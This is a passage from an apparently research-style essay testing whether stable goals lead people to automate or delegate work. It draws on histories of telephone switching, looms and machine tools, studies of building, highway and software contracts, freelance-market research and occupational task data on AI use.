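Telephone switching took decades to automate, even though callers rarely change their minds about whom they want to reach in the few seconds it takes to connect them. This suggests that stable goals weren't enough to make a job one of the first to be automated. Almon Strowger invented a mechanical switch in 1889, but AT&T, which dominated the American telephone industry, didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 and didn't replace its last local operators until 1978.

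Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, tried to explain why AT&T was slow to replace telephone operators with mechanical switches. Part of the reason was technical, since the switches didn't match operators for speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. But operators were also tied to almost everything else the company did. They timed calls for billing and helped people who didn't know a number, and AT&T had designed its handsets, directories and numbering around them. In big cities, a caller gave the operator the name of an exchange and four digits. The dial could send only digits, so AT&T put letters on it and let callers dial the start of the name.

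Feigenbaum and Gross show why such connections matter with a simple model that doesn't depend on whether callers know what they want. Each activity in a firm costs 1 before any savings, and involves its own task and a central task that every activity shares, here switching. Automating either task saves α/2, and doing both tasks the same way, whether by hand or by machine, saves a further β. A firm that automates only the central task gains α/2 on each activity but loses β. If β is larger than α/2, its costs go up even if the machine is free. Automating everything gains α and keeps β, but the firm then has to pay for machines for every task.

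Scale mattered here as well. With 45,000 subscribers, an exchange area has more than a billion possible connections, and AT&T's costs rose quickly as its networks grew. It therefore recommended machines for large cities first. By 1930, 32 percent of its system used dial telephones, and by 1940, 60 percent. (Some of the small independent companies had started earlier and at the other end, in rural exchanges where it was hard to staff a switchboard all night.)

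Telephone companies automated local calls first, while operators continued to handle long-distance calls, requests for information and emergencies. In cities of up to 100,000 people, Feigenbaum and Gross found that switching to dial cut the number of operators by nearly half. The goals behind the remaining work don't look unstable. People calling long distance or asking for a number knew whom they wanted to reach. But long-distance calls were harder to connect, and people who needed a number couldn't state their goal in a form the machine accepted. These two difficulties seem to explain the division of labour better than callers changing their goals does.

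Callers could still change the goal by hanging up and dialling again. But dialling made them do some of the work of stating the goal that the operator had done, and some resented it.

### Share trading

An investor's order to buy 500 shares of a company at no more than $40 each is a complete goal. The decision behind it is usually much less settled, since the investor may reconsider with every piece of news. Exchanges automated order handling first. In 1976 the New York Stock Exchange began sending small orders to the trading floor electronically, and in 1977 the Toronto Stock Exchange introduced a system that matched buyers and sellers by computer. Brokers later developed programs that split a large order into many small ones and spread them over hours to avoid moving the price. For a long time, people still made most of the decisions about what to buy.

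The hypothesis predicts this sequence, but so do several other explanations. Filling an order is easier than picking a good investment, and it is much easier to check. The investor can compare the price paid with the market price that day, while a bad choice of company might take ten years to show.

Index funds are more informative. The first one for ordinary investors opened in 1976, the same year as New York's electronic orders, and it bought shares from a published list instead of relying on anyone's judgment. An investor who had settled on "own a bit of everything" could therefore hand over the choice of shares as well. Investors who still wanted to pick winners mostly kept paying people to do it. Both groups were deciding which shares to own, but the first had stopped revising what they wanted. They had also made the choice routine, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect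 of stable preferences.

Investors can cancel an order only until someone fills it. Faster execution leaves less time to reconsider, and also less time to stop a machine that is doing something nobody wants. In August 2012, a faulty program at the broker Knight Capital kept sending orders after it had filled the customers' requests. The customers hadn't changed their minds, but the program failed to register that their orders were complete. It ran for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

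### Looms and machine tools

Changing fashions kept the goals of patterned silk weaving from settling, but part of the work was automated anyway. Before the nineteenth century, a weaver of complicated patterns needed an assistant to pull cords that lifted the right threads for each pass of the shuttle. In 1804 Joseph Marie Jacquard, working in Lyon, introduced a mechanism that replaced the assistant with a chain of punched cards. Each card controlled one row of the pattern, with a hole wherever a hook should lift its thread. To weave a different pattern, the weaver hung up a different chain.

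Jacquard built his weaving machine for customers who hadn't agreed on a pattern and would want a new one the next year, and others had done the same before him. Basile Bouchon was using perforated paper to select threads in 1725, sixty years before Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom for plain cloth. Cartwright's loom automated the motion and Bouchon's device the pattern, but inventors clearly didn't leave changing designs until last.

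Numerical control brought the same approach to metal. In 1952, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated a milling machine that followed instructions on punched tape. The US Air Force had paid for the work because it needed complicated aircraft parts in small batches. A dedicated machine like Ford's would have made no sense for a part that the designers might alter after fifty copies. By the end of the decade, engineers had developed a programming language that made the tapes easier to prepare.

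*Automation, Transfer Machinery, and Mass Production in the U.S. Automobile Industry* (2000) describes how carmakers invested heavily after the Second World War in transfer machines, which carry an engine automatically from one cutting station to the next. Then the companies began competing on horsepower, and the machines couldn't accommodate even minor changes in design. The goal they had automated for turned out not to be stable, but the carmakers didn't abandon automation. In the late 1950s they responded with "building-block automation" to make the equipment more flexible.

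In all these cases, the goal still had to last for a while. What differed was how long.

| Machine | What has to stay the same | What it takes to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Ford's Model T machinery | The design of the car, for years | Six to nine months of retooling in 1927 |
| Chevrolet's more flexible plants | This year's model | A few weeks |
| Process controller | The set point, for long enough that most of the work is correcting disturbances | Adjusting the controller, plus some work by hand for a large change |
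| Dial telephone | The number, while the call connects | Hanging up and dialling again |
| Jacquard loom | The pattern, for one length of cloth | Hanging up another chain of cards, after someone has punched it |

The Jacquard loom is the strongest historical evidence against the simple hypothesis that people keep doing work themselves when their goals keep changing. It is compatible with a narrower version, in which a goal must last long enough to justify the work of setting up the machine for it. That work could be substantial. A portrait of Jacquard woven in 1839 took about 24,000 cards. But a workshop could keep the cards and reuse them whenever a customer wanted an old pattern, while Ford couldn't store its Model T production setup and return to it in the same way.

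Even with cards, a customer who decided against roses after the weaver had made ten metres of them still had to pay for that cloth. Most AI systems resemble the loom more than Ford's milling machine, since a user can redirect them with a sentence. The remaining loss is the work done before the user changed their mind.

Programmable machines also changed who could revise the goal. A machinist working by hand can see that a cut looks wrong and change it on the spot. With numerical control, someone in an office may write the instructions in advance. The historian David Noble included this in his political critique of automation, and Bissell quotes his question about technical progress, "progress for whom?" Managers who wanted that control had a reason to buy the machines regardless of how often designs changed.

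### When the machine keeps the goal fixed

Owners may stop changing their goals because they have already bought the machines. Utterback describes mature factories whose steps are so closely linked that a small change to one can force changes in the others and in the product. Managers in such firms reward small improvements and discourage ideas that would disrupt production. Finding a stable goal and a lot of automation in such a factory therefore doesn't show that the stability led to the automation.

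For Ford, the order of events at the beginning supports the hypothesis. The company tried five engines, settled on a design and then bought the special tools. The later years are harder to interpret. By the 1920s the company owned a huge amount of equipment for making one car, which gave it a reason to keep making that car. Henry Ford's dislike of being contradicted is another explanation, and historians can't test what a different owner would have done. The equipment didn't stop the company from changing how it made the car, since Potter reports that it sometimes replaced machines that were only a month old. But replacing a machine to make the same car more cheaply is a much smaller step than abandoning the car.

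The company may also have settled its goal in order to mechanise. The Model T's design included manufacturing improvements from the start, such as an engine block cast in one piece, and according to Potter, Ford announced in 1912 that the car would come only in black. The principal would then have chosen stability with the machines already in mind. An employer today might likewise standardise a report so that an AI system can write it. The task would look stable in a later survey, although the employer used to ask for something different every month.

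Programmable machines could have the opposite effect. If new patterns cost less, a silk merchant can order them more often, so the goals of Jacquard loom owners might look less stable than before. Measuring goal revision after automation would then overestimate how stable goals originally were for tasks given to rigid machines and underestimate it for tasks given to flexible ones. This would exaggerate the link between stable goals and dedicated machinery, and might completely hide a link between stable goals and programmable machinery.

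The comparison between engine and body plants supports the hypothesis if engineers were already changing engines less often than bodies before the first transfer machines of the 1920s and 1930s. If the difference appeared only afterwards, the machines probably caused much of it. The post-war horsepower race suggests that rigid equipment can delay changes without preventing them, since carmakers eventually rebuilt their equipment to supply the more powerful engines buyers wanted.

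### Missing failures

Utterback warns that firms that automate too soon may end up with expensive plants that are obsolete on the day they open. Presumably some firms made that mistake, but histories of automation tend to be about machines that worked, and Utterback acknowledges that historical data on innovation are "necessarily incomplete".

Suppose, for example, that 20 firms buy dedicated machinery, ten with settled designs and ten without. Eight of the first ten survive, but only two of the second. A historian who studies the ten survivors will find that eight automated after their design had settled, and may conclude that owners wait. But the owners were just as willing to automate before. The historian has found that automating an unsettled design tends to go badly. That is useful to know, but the hypothesis is about what people delegate, including the people who regret it.

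Utterback counts 75 car firms in 1923, of which 23 left the industry or merged within two years. Their records would help show whether owners really waited to automate until their designs were settled, or whether those who didn't wait are missing from the history. We know about some of Ford's failures because Ford was successful enough to attract historians. In 1916 it gave up on a custom piston-making machine that had cost $180,000 and went back to simple lathes. The design of the car was as settled as any in the industry, but the machine still failed because it was bad at making pistons.

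Hindsight creates a related problem. We call the Model T a dominant design because it lasted, but Ford's managers had to choose their tools before they knew it would. A fair test would use how likely a design change seemed at the time. Researchers also disagree about what a dominant design is. *Toward a Systematic Framework for Research on Dominant Designs* (2005), a review of the evidence, found that they differ on what causes dominant designs and on the level at which to study them, such as a whole product or one of its parts. With so many definitions available, a researcher can fairly easily find some settled design that came before any successful machine.

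The telephone study avoids much of this problem because it includes places that didn't automate. Feigenbaum and Gross assembled data on 2,992 American cities, only 332 of which had switched to dial by the 1940 census. They found that market size was closely related to when a city switched. But callers in all of those cities wanted much the same thing from a telephone exchange, so we can't learn from comparing the cities what would have happened if some callers had kept changing their minds.

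## Do people hand contractors the tasks whose goals are settled?

Someone who needs work done can often write the goal into a contract and pay a fixed price for the result. Alternatively, they can pay for time and materials or use their own staff, which makes it easier to redirect the work. If stable goals make delegation easier, buyers who know what they want should choose fixed-price contracts more often than buyers who don't.

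Contracts are in some ways better evidence than the history of machines. Buyers make the choice repeatedly, often for similar projects in the same area, and before anyone knows how the work will turn out. A list of contracts therefore includes the bad decisions, which histories of successful machines tend to leave out.

### Bidding or bargaining for a building

*Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement* (Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis, 2003) covers 4,087 private, non-residential building projects in Northern California from 1995 to 2000. The owners negotiated with a chosen contractor on 43.3 percent of the projects, invited selected firms to bid on 37.2 percent, and let any bonded contractor bid on 18.4 percent. Public agencies in the same region used open bidding 97 percent of the time, largely because of laws that favor it.

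The data don't record which kind of contract each owner signed. Bajari and colleagues rely on industry sources for the claim that auctions almost always lead to a fixed price, while most negotiated contracts are cost-plus and so easier to adapt to changes. The researchers expected owners of complex projects to negotiate, as the theory of building contracts predicts. They measured complexity by a project's estimated value, its floor area and the number of kinds of work it needed, such as plumbing and wiring.

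All three measures were associated with more negotiation. For a project with a 43 percent chance of negotiation, the main estimates imply that doubling both the value and the floor area would raise the chance to about 49 percent, a real but not huge difference. An owner who had already appeared in the data was about six percentage points less likely to negotiate than a newcomer. Bajari and colleagues think experienced owners find the paperwork of an auction less of a burden. Experienced owners may also have a better idea of what they want, which would fit the hypothesis, but the data don't show whether they do.

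None of these measures shows whether the owner's goal was stable. A large hotel may be the tenth identical one its owner has built, while someone opening a small restaurant may redesign the dining room twice. Bajari and colleagues also reproduce earlier figures on why building plans change. In the five studies that counted changes in scope, these made up 13.5 to 44.8 percent of the total. The other main causes were faulty plans and unexpected site conditions, and in both cases the owner may still want the same building.

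Buyers have other reasons to negotiate a complex project. A contractor who joins early can point out mistakes in the plans, while one who spots a mistake before an auction has reason to keep quiet, bid low and charge for the correction later. Bajari and colleagues say their results can't separate this explanation from the need for flexibility. They did test another explanation, that large projects attract too few bidders for an auction to work, but found that larger projects attracted slightly more.

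The data also include no outcomes, so they can't show that owners who auctioned complex projects regretted it. The 2003 paper's abstract says that auctions perform poorly for such projects, but the abstract of the published version, Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2009), says only that they "may perform poorly".

Every project in the study went to a contractor, so the evidence is about how owners delegate, not whether they do. Cost-plus contracts require more administration by the buyer, who must monitor spending. If negotiation is a proxy for cost-plus, then owners delegated complex projects too but supervised them more closely. The latitude version of the hypothesis predicts this, with complexity standing in for an unsettled goal.

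### What a change costs on a highway

Flexibility is worth paying for only if changing a fixed contract is expensive. *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts* (Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, 2007) estimates that expense from 414 paving contracts auctioned by California's transportation department. For each job, the department listed the quantities it expected to need, such as tons of asphalt, and contractors bid a price per unit. The final payment nearly always differed from the winning bid, because the quantities were wrong or the work changed.

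The estimate depends on how contractors bid when they expect changes. The researchers found that contractors bid 96 cents more for each extra dollar they could expect the department to pay for additional work. If that dollar were pure profit and every bidder expected it, competition would push bids down by a dollar. Contractors therefore behaved as though earning the dollar would cost them $1.96.

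| Kind of change | Example | Estimated cost to the contractor per dollar of change |
|---|---|---|
| Extra work | Digging out unstable ground found under the road | $1.96 |
| Price adjusted upward | More pay for an item after its quantity changed | $2.57 |
| Price adjusted downward | Less pay for an item that ran far over its estimate | $2.71 |
| Deduction | A penalty for finishing late | $6.36 |

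Extra work is the row closest to goal revision, but $1.96 probably overstates the cost of changing course because Bajari and colleagues couldn't fully observe what the extra work itself cost. If a dollar's worth of work costs about a dollar to do, disruption and haggling account for the remaining 96 cents or so, which is still a lot. The much larger figure for deductions reflects disputes over who was to blame for late work, since the department had wanted the road on time all along.

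In the published version, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis (2014) estimate the total cost of adapting at 7.5 to 14 percent of the winning bid. The public pays this even when a job goes smoothly, because contractors include the expected cost in their bids.

A principal who makes fewer changes seems to pay less. Texas sharply cut its spending on highway change orders in the mid-2000s. De Silva, Dunne and colleagues estimate that changes raised bidders' costs by 4 to 6 percent before the cut and by closer to 1 percent after it.

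These studies measure the cost of each change, K and L in the earlier calculation, but provide very little evidence of how often principals revise their goals. Bajari and colleagues' example of a change in scope is the unstable ground in the table. The department wanted a sound road both before and after anyone found it, so only the circumstances had changed. The agencies also had little choice about auctioning the work. The highway evidence therefore supports one premise of the hypothesis, that redirecting an agent under a fixed contract is expensive, but does not show that principals act on it.

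It is unclear how much of that expense would remain with an AI agent, because the estimates don't separate the cost of haggling over a change, which an AI agent avoids, from the cost of interrupting work already under way, which it doesn't.

### Keeping the work inside the firm

A firm with an unsettled goal can also avoid outside contractors. Costinot, Oldenski and Rauch (2009), in *Adaptation and the Boundary of Multinational Firms*, looked for this in American imports, which a US company may buy from an independent supplier or from a foreign business within the same group. They expected companies to buy within the group more often where production raises problems that nobody can write into a contract, because a firm can settle such problems internally without renegotiating.

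To measure this, they took the O*NET rating of how important "making decisions and solving problems" is in each occupation and averaged it within 17 broad groups of occupations. They treated groups with lower averages as more routine. They then used American employment figures to work out how much each of 77 manufacturing sectors relied on each group, so a sector full of engineers scored as less routine than one full of machine operators. They compared these scores with customs data for 2000 to 2006, in which two businesses count as related if one owns at least 6 percent of the other.

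Costinot and colleagues found that less routine sectors did more of their trade within firms. In their simplest test, they compared pairs of sectors country by country, and the less routine sector had the higher share of within-firm trade in 67 percent of the comparisons. In their main regressions, a one-standard-deviation fall in routineness raised the share of imports traded within firms by at least 0.26 standard deviations, or about 7 percent of import value.

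That result rests on seven sectors. A sector's average can hide a mixture of very routine and very non-routine jobs, so the researchers looked for sectors they could rank unambiguously. They counted one sector as less routine than another only if, wherever they drew the line between routine and non-routine jobs, at least as large a share of its workers fell on the non-routine side. Every pair among the seven met this test, which ranked them from aerospace, the least routine, to seafood, the most. Even among these sectors, the pattern does not hold for every pair. In 2006, 32 percent of aerospace imports came from related firms, compared with 35 percent for bakeries.

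When Costinot and colleagues included all manufacturing sectors, the effect fell to between 0.07 and 0.18, with the lowest estimate coming after they controlled for other differences. With those controls, research spending mattered about twice as much as routineness. A company with trade secrets has a separate reason to keep production in-house, whether or not its goals change. Car manufacturing fits particularly badly because it was among the more routine sectors (61st of 77), yet 92 percent of car imports came from related firms, the highest share of any sector.

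Problem solving is also a poor measure of goal revision. The rating measures how often a worker has to find a new way to reach a goal, not whether the goal changed or who changed it. Protective services, which include police officers and firefighters, ranked second of the 17 groups. Firefighters make hard decisions quickly, but the owner of a burning house wants the fire out from start to finish. Computer and mathematical jobs, which include work on exactly stated problems, ranked first. Sales ranked 15th, even though customers often change their minds, and the group that includes designers ranked eighth.

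In a preliminary study, *The Task Composition of Offshoring by U.S. Multinationals*, Oldenski (2010) found a similar division inside companies. American firms tended to move routine activities to their foreign branches and keep complex, non-routine ones at headquarters. A former vice president at Lehman Brothers told Oldenski that the bank had successfully sent abroad the job of looking up share prices and putting them into presentations, but that a trial with more "strategic" work failed. Ownership can't explain this pattern, because both locations belonged to the same firm. Distance might explain it, since someone down the hall is easier to redirect and check on than someone eight time zones away.

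### Software and changing requirements

Research on software contracts comes closer to measuring how settled the goal is. A client who hires a software company usually pays either a fixed price or by the hour, an arrangement the industry calls "time and materials". Several researchers have measured requirements uncertainty, roughly how unsure the parties are about what the software must do. *Contracts in Offshore Software Development*, for example, examined 93 projects by a leading Indian company and found that this uncertainty helped explain which contract the two sides chose.

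Dongus, Yetton and colleagues (2014), in *Transaction Cost Economics and Industry Maturity in IT Outsourcing*, combined 29 studies covering 6,343 projects. In samples from 2001 or earlier, requirements uncertainty had a correlation of 0.23 with paying by the hour. The hypothesis predicts this direction, but the relationship is weak, since uncertainty would account for only about 5 percent of the variation in contract type. In later samples the correlation was 0.08, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero.

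The earlier figure comes from four samples and the later one from six, and their margins of error overlap, so the fall could be due to chance. But when Dongus and colleagues pooled all their measures of uncertainty, including project size and technical complexity, they found a statistically significant decline, from 0.14 to 0.05. Publication bias probably doesn't explain much of this, because only eight of the 29 studies were designed to test the relationship, and most of the others reported it in passing.

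Dongus and colleagues think that as the industry matured, IT services became more standardised, which left less uncertainty to plan for, and clients learned to notice when a vendor was overcharging for a change. If they are right about the clients, then uncertain clients used to avoid fixed prices partly because they feared being exploited, and much of the effect disappeared along with that fear. An AI system has no private reason to inflate the cost of a revision, so in that case we may overestimate how much an unsettled goal would discourage people from delegating to AI if we judge by the contracts of the 1990s.

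Requirements uncertainty differs somewhat from goal revision. A hospital may know that it wants a system for booking appointments but be unable to list everything the system must do, in which case the difficulty is writing the specification. Many of the studies also sorted contracts into two types, so a fixed-price contract that allowed agreed changes might be counted the same as one that allowed none.

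Vendors also influence the contract. A software company that expects a client to change its mind can refuse a fixed price or add a large margin to it. Some of the link between uncertain requirements and hourly pay may therefore reflect vendors' reluctance to bear the cost of those changes.

### From contractors to AI

A firm can redirect an AI agent without drawing up a new agreement, so it may give AI the unsettled work that it keeps away from contractors. Researchers could test this by checking whose work AI replaces. If AI mostly replaced colleagues who could be asked to start again, that would cast serious doubt on the hypothesis that people delegate tasks to AI when their preferences are stable. Mostly replacing contractors on fixed-price jobs would instead suggest that firms give AI the same settled tasks they give contractors.

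Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) comes close to answering this question. The research group and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed American adults in July 2026 about ten common work tasks. They asked whether AI now did all or nearly all of any task that the worker or their team used to hand to a coworker or contractor. Twenty percent named at least one such task. The most common was data analysis, named by 7.1 percent of respondents, followed by reading work documents at 5.7 percent and maintaining records at 5.3 percent.

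The question did not separate contractors from coworkers, which limits its use here. The ranking is also hard to interpret. Maintaining records has about as stable a goal as any office task, but a manager who asks for an analysis of falling sales may well want a different one after seeing the first. The percentages are also shares of all respondents, so a task that many people do can rank high even if few of them have handed it over. Only 25 percent of workers who maintain records used AI for it, the lowest share for any of the ten tasks, compared with 57 percent of those who design computer systems or software.

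Epoch AI also asked how much workers edited what the AI gave them. They used 66 percent of outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid 5 percent. Editing is an unreliable measure of how often goals changed, because workers can also revise a goal by sending another prompt, which the survey didn't count. Someone who rewrites a report may also be fixing the AI's mistakes.

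Freelance marketplaces should offer a better test, because their clients choose between fixed and hourly pay for each job. *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization* (Siddiq and Zhang, 2026) analysed 2.26 million contracts on Upwork, one of the largest such sites, and 61 percent were fixed-price. Its main findings are about hiring, not contract type. In the fields most exposed to AI, a freelancer's experience and credentials became less useful for predicting who got hired after ChatGPT appeared, and price became slightly more useful.

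No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to compare how much fixed-price and hourly work AI has displaced. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) separates the two kinds of contract on Upwork, but only to compare AI-related postings with others. Clients offered larger fixed budgets for AI-related projects and bought more hours of AI-related work, at about the same hourly rate. These results cover people hired because of AI and leave out those whom clients stopped hiring.

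The evidence on displacement is suggestive. *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, from the Vienna research institute CSH, describes a study of more than three million postings from about a year before and after ChatGPT's release. Jobs writing "About Us" pages fell by 50 percent, and jobs translating between Western languages fell by 30 percent. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that, among the kinds of work AI can replace, short-term jobs declined most. Qiao, Rui and Xiong (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, found that translators lost work while web developers gained it.

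Clients who order a translation usually want the same thing throughout the job, whereas people who order websites often change their minds when they see one. Short jobs also leave less time for second thoughts, so the hypothesis could explain all of these results. But short jobs tend to be simpler, and language models happened to be good at translation early on. Upwork's own figures, reported in Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* (2025), suggest that AI is replacing low-complexity, repetitive work, which would make routineness the explanation.

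Upwork's records could probably separate these explanations. A researcher could take translation jobs of similar length and budget and check whether fixed-price postings fell faster than hourly ones after ChatGPT's release. It would be better to count how often clients changed what they were asking for, using their messages with freelancers from before 2022, because hourly pay is only a sign that a client might change their mind. Some clients choose it because they don't know how long the work will take.

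## What do occupational task data show?

Occupational databases cover nearly all the work that people do for an employer, most of which contracts leave out. Economists have long used these databases to explain or predict which tasks machines take over. Some of the ratings in them come close to measuring how stable a goal is, though nobody designed them for that purpose.

### Meeting standards and making plans

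Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, tested the idea that computers replace people in tasks that follow explicit rules and make people more productive at solving problems and dealing with others. They took their measures from the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, the predecessor of O*NET, choosing one of its 44 scales to represent each of five kinds of work. Department of Labor examiners had observed people at work and rated more than 12,000 occupations on these scales.

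| Kind of work | What the examiners rated | Example | Average in 1970 | Average in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine cognitive | Meeting set limits, tolerances or standards | Checking bottles with a gauge | 53.1 | 44.4 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | Attaching hands to watches | 53.5 | 49.2 |
| Non-routine interactive | Direction, control and planning | Commanding a fishing crew | 50.7 | 62.2 |
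| Non-routine analytic | Mathematics | Analysing the aerodynamics of a missile | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| Non-routine manual | Coordination of eye, hand and foot | Driving a bus | 46.2 | 41.3 |

The averages are percentiles of the 1960 workforce, so every kind of work averages 50 in that year. By 1998 the average for direction and planning was 62.2, meaning the average job scored about as high on it as a job at the 62nd percentile in 1960.

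For routine cognitive work, the examiners rated whether a job required "the precise attainment of set limits, tolerances, or standards", which is close to asking whether someone decides how success will be judged before the work begins. For non-routine interactive work, they rated responsibility for directing, controlling or planning an activity, which often includes setting its goals. Between 1970 and 1998, the standards measure fell by 8.7 points and the planning measure rose by 11.5. The standards measure had been rising in the 1960s, when few workplaces had computers.

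Computers seem to be part of the reason for the change. In the 1990s, if computer use grew 10 percentage points a decade faster in one industry than in another, the faster industry's standards score typically fell by about 1.8 points more over the decade, and its planning score rose by about 1.5 points more. Autor and colleagues found no significant relationship like this in the 1960s, so the industries that later bought computers don't seem to have been changing this way already. But even in the 1990s, computer use accounted for only 7 percent of the differences between industries in the standards score and 5 percent in the planning score.

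The same shift happened within individual occupations. When examiners rated occupations again between 1977 and 1991, those that had computerised fastest tended to show the largest declines in work done to set standards. The paper's example is secretaries, whose entry in a 1976 government handbook mentions typing, shorthand and dealing with callers. By 2000, the entry included training new staff and doing research on the internet.

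The growth in planning is harder to attribute to computers. Among women, the average planning score rose from 26.4 in 1960 to 59.9 in 1998, while among men it rose only from 58.4 to 63.9. During these decades women were entering professions and management for reasons that had little to do with computers. Autor and colleagues found broadly similar patterns for both sexes, but among women the link between computers and planning was not statistically significant.

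The standards and planning measures don't capture how stable goals are, so these results can't establish that people give computers the tasks with fixed goals and keep the job of setting goals, though they could be read that way. A machinist who works to a thousandth of an inch would score high on the standards measure even if the designer altered the part every week. A fishing boat captain scores high on planning, although the boat's owner presumably wants the same thing from every voyage. A standard that someone can test with a gauge is also easy to check, so the standards measure mixes properties that the hypothesis needs to separate.

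Some of the paper's own examples suggest that computerisation depended more on whether a task could be reduced to rules than on whether its goals were stable. Autor and colleagues class reading the handwriting on a personal cheque and driving through city traffic as non-routine. The goals of these tasks are as stable as payroll's, but computers at the time did them badly because nobody could write down the rules. The Jacquard loom, which the paper treats as arguably the first digital computer, followed its cards exactly, whichever pattern the merchant had ordered that season. The 1960 to 1998 results are therefore mainly evidence about what programmers could write rules for. They don't refute the hypothesis, which compares tasks of similar difficulty.

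There is one hint that fixed standards matter separately from repetition. The economists replaced the standards scale with a blend of four scales, one of which measured repetitive work. The original scale was significantly related to computer use in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, but the blend was only in the 1990s. If computers had mainly been taking over repetitive work, adding a measure of repetition should have strengthened the relationship. But the blend also included colour discrimination and vocational training, which may have added noise.

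### Forecasts that depended on clear goals

Software that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to write down the rules, so economists needed a new way to predict which tasks it would do. In 2017 Erik Brynjolfsson and Tom Mitchell listed conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning, such as having clearly definable goals and a learned relationship that doesn't change quickly. They then worked with Daniel Rock to develop a suitability score for the tasks in O*NET.

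The condition covers cases where the relationship changes quickly but the goal stays the same, as when a bank has to retrain its fraud filter because thieves change their methods. It also covers cases closer to goal revision, as when a clothing shop has to retrain its recommendation system because customers now want something else.

*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) provides survey data for comparing such scores with what workers went on to do. The survey covered about 5,000 American adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. Each worker saw the ten most important O*NET activities for their occupation and marked the ones they did, then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. By May 2026, 45 percent of workers used it for their jobs.

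The comparison includes *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, which rates whether a language model could at least double a worker's productivity at a task. It also includes a score by Michael Webb, based on how closely patents match a job's tasks, and one by Edward Felten and colleagues, based on how much a job depends on abilities that AI systems have demonstrated.

| Score | Does it rate goals? | Correlation with AI use across occupations | Variation it accounts for |
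|---|---|---|---|
| Suitability for machine learning (2018) | Yes, among other conditions | 0.08 | 0.6% |
| *GPTs are GPTs*, narrowest version | No | 0.21 | 4.5% |
| Webb's patent score (2020) | No | 0.48 | 23% |
| *GPTs are GPTs*, broadest version | No | 0.70 | 50% |
| Felten's ability score (2021) | No | 0.73 | 53% |

The only score in the table that includes clarity of goals has almost no relationship with who uses AI. (In their introduction, Bick and colleagues give the range as 5 to 53 percent, which leaves this score out.) This result is weak evidence against the hypothesis. Brynjolfsson and his colleagues had in mind systems that learn a single job, which a user couldn't redirect with a sentence. Clear goals were also only part of their score, and most occupations scored within about half a point of each other. A fairer test would rate tasks on goal clarity and speed of change alone,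 and compare those ratings with AI use.

The newer scores also changed which workers AI was expected to affect. *GPTs are GPTs* found higher exposure in better-paid occupations, contrary to earlier evaluations of machine learning. That forecast has held up well, as the heaviest users in the survey include computer scientists, financial advisers and chief executives.

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47 percent of American employment was at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They assumed that machines would struggle with a few "bottlenecks", including negotiation. Goals can change during bargaining, as in the trust dispute between siblings, so jobs that involve a lot of negotiation may well have less stable goals. But a purchasing manager who haggles over steel would also score high on negotiation, despite wanting a low price throughout.

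In 2013, Frey and Osborne put the probability of automation at 98 percent for bank tellers and under 2 percent for chief executives. In the survey by Bick and colleagues, 18 percent of tellers used generative AI for work, compared with 80 percent of chief executives. Someone using the 2013 estimates to guess which of these two occupations would take up AI first would have guessed wrong. The survey doesn't settle whether the forecast of automation was right, because executives who use AI still have their jobs, and a cash machine can replace a teller without generative AI.

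Daron Acemoglu distinguished easy tasks from hard ones in a 2024 forecast of AI's effect on productivity. Easy tasks, such as boiling an egg, have a reliable measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Hard tasks, such as finding the cause of a persistent cough and choosing a treatment, depend on context and lack an objective measure of success to learn from. The patient's goal of getting rid of the cough doesn't change, so the distinction depends more on how easily results can be checked than on how stable preferences are.

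Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66 percent over ten years, or 0.53 percent after allowing for hard tasks. The ten years aren't over, but the estimate relied on judgments of what GPT-4 could help with, and Bick and colleagues note that the same method gives notably different results with newer models. Workers also haven't confined AI to easy tasks. Of those who prepare research reports, 61 percent use AI to do so, as do 55 percent of those who develop marketing plans or strategies, though neither task has an obvious measure of success. The distinction between easy and hard tasks fits medicine better, since only 4 percent of workers who evaluate patients' or clients' conditions use AI to do so, but fear of liability could also explain that figure.

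### Where workers use AI more than expected

A score for what AI can do roughly controls for a task's difficulty. Bick and colleagues used the broadest such score from *GPTs are GPTs* to predict how many workers would use AI for each task, then listed the tasks where the prediction was furthest off. If stable goals encouraged people to use AI, more workers than predicted should use it for tasks with fixed standards.

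For several tasks with stable preferences, AI use was well below the predicted level. Checking documents for accuracy or compliance is one of the clearest examples of office work done to a set standard, yet only 8 percent of workers used AI for it, compared with a predicted 28 percent. The prediction was also 28 percent for developing business or marketing plans, where a boss may want something different after reading the first draft, but the actual share was 52 percent. There were exceptions to this pattern. AI use most exceeded the prediction for obtaining formal documents or authorisation, where preferences are usually stable because applicants want the same permit throughout the process.

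Receptionists, tellers and data entry keyers use AI much less than predicted, while chief executives and information security analysts use it much more. Bick and colleagues suggest that occupations with surprisingly high use tend to give workers more autonomy, which may make it easier to try new tools, but they didn't test this with a measure of autonomy. Laundry workers and shuttle drivers, who also use AI more than predicted, don't fit this explanation well. The survey had as few as 20 respondents for some occupations, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

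At face value, this is evidence against the quantity version of the hypothesis, that people use AI for a larger share of their stable tasks. But clerical work often involves confidential records and strict procedures, which Bick and colleagues think may keep AI out. Older software may also have taken over the most stable tasks long before the survey. For example, a payroll clerk whose program has calculated deductions since the 1990s has no reason to ask a chatbot to calculate them.

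A better defence of the hypothesis is that the survey question is about tasks AI regularly helps with, and help can fall well short of delegation. A manager who asks for ten marketing plans, throws away nine and rewrites the last has still made all the decisions. Such use would fit the latitude version of the hypothesis, in which people use AI freely for unsettled work but watch it closely. The survey didn't measure how much workers let AI decide, so it can't confirm this.

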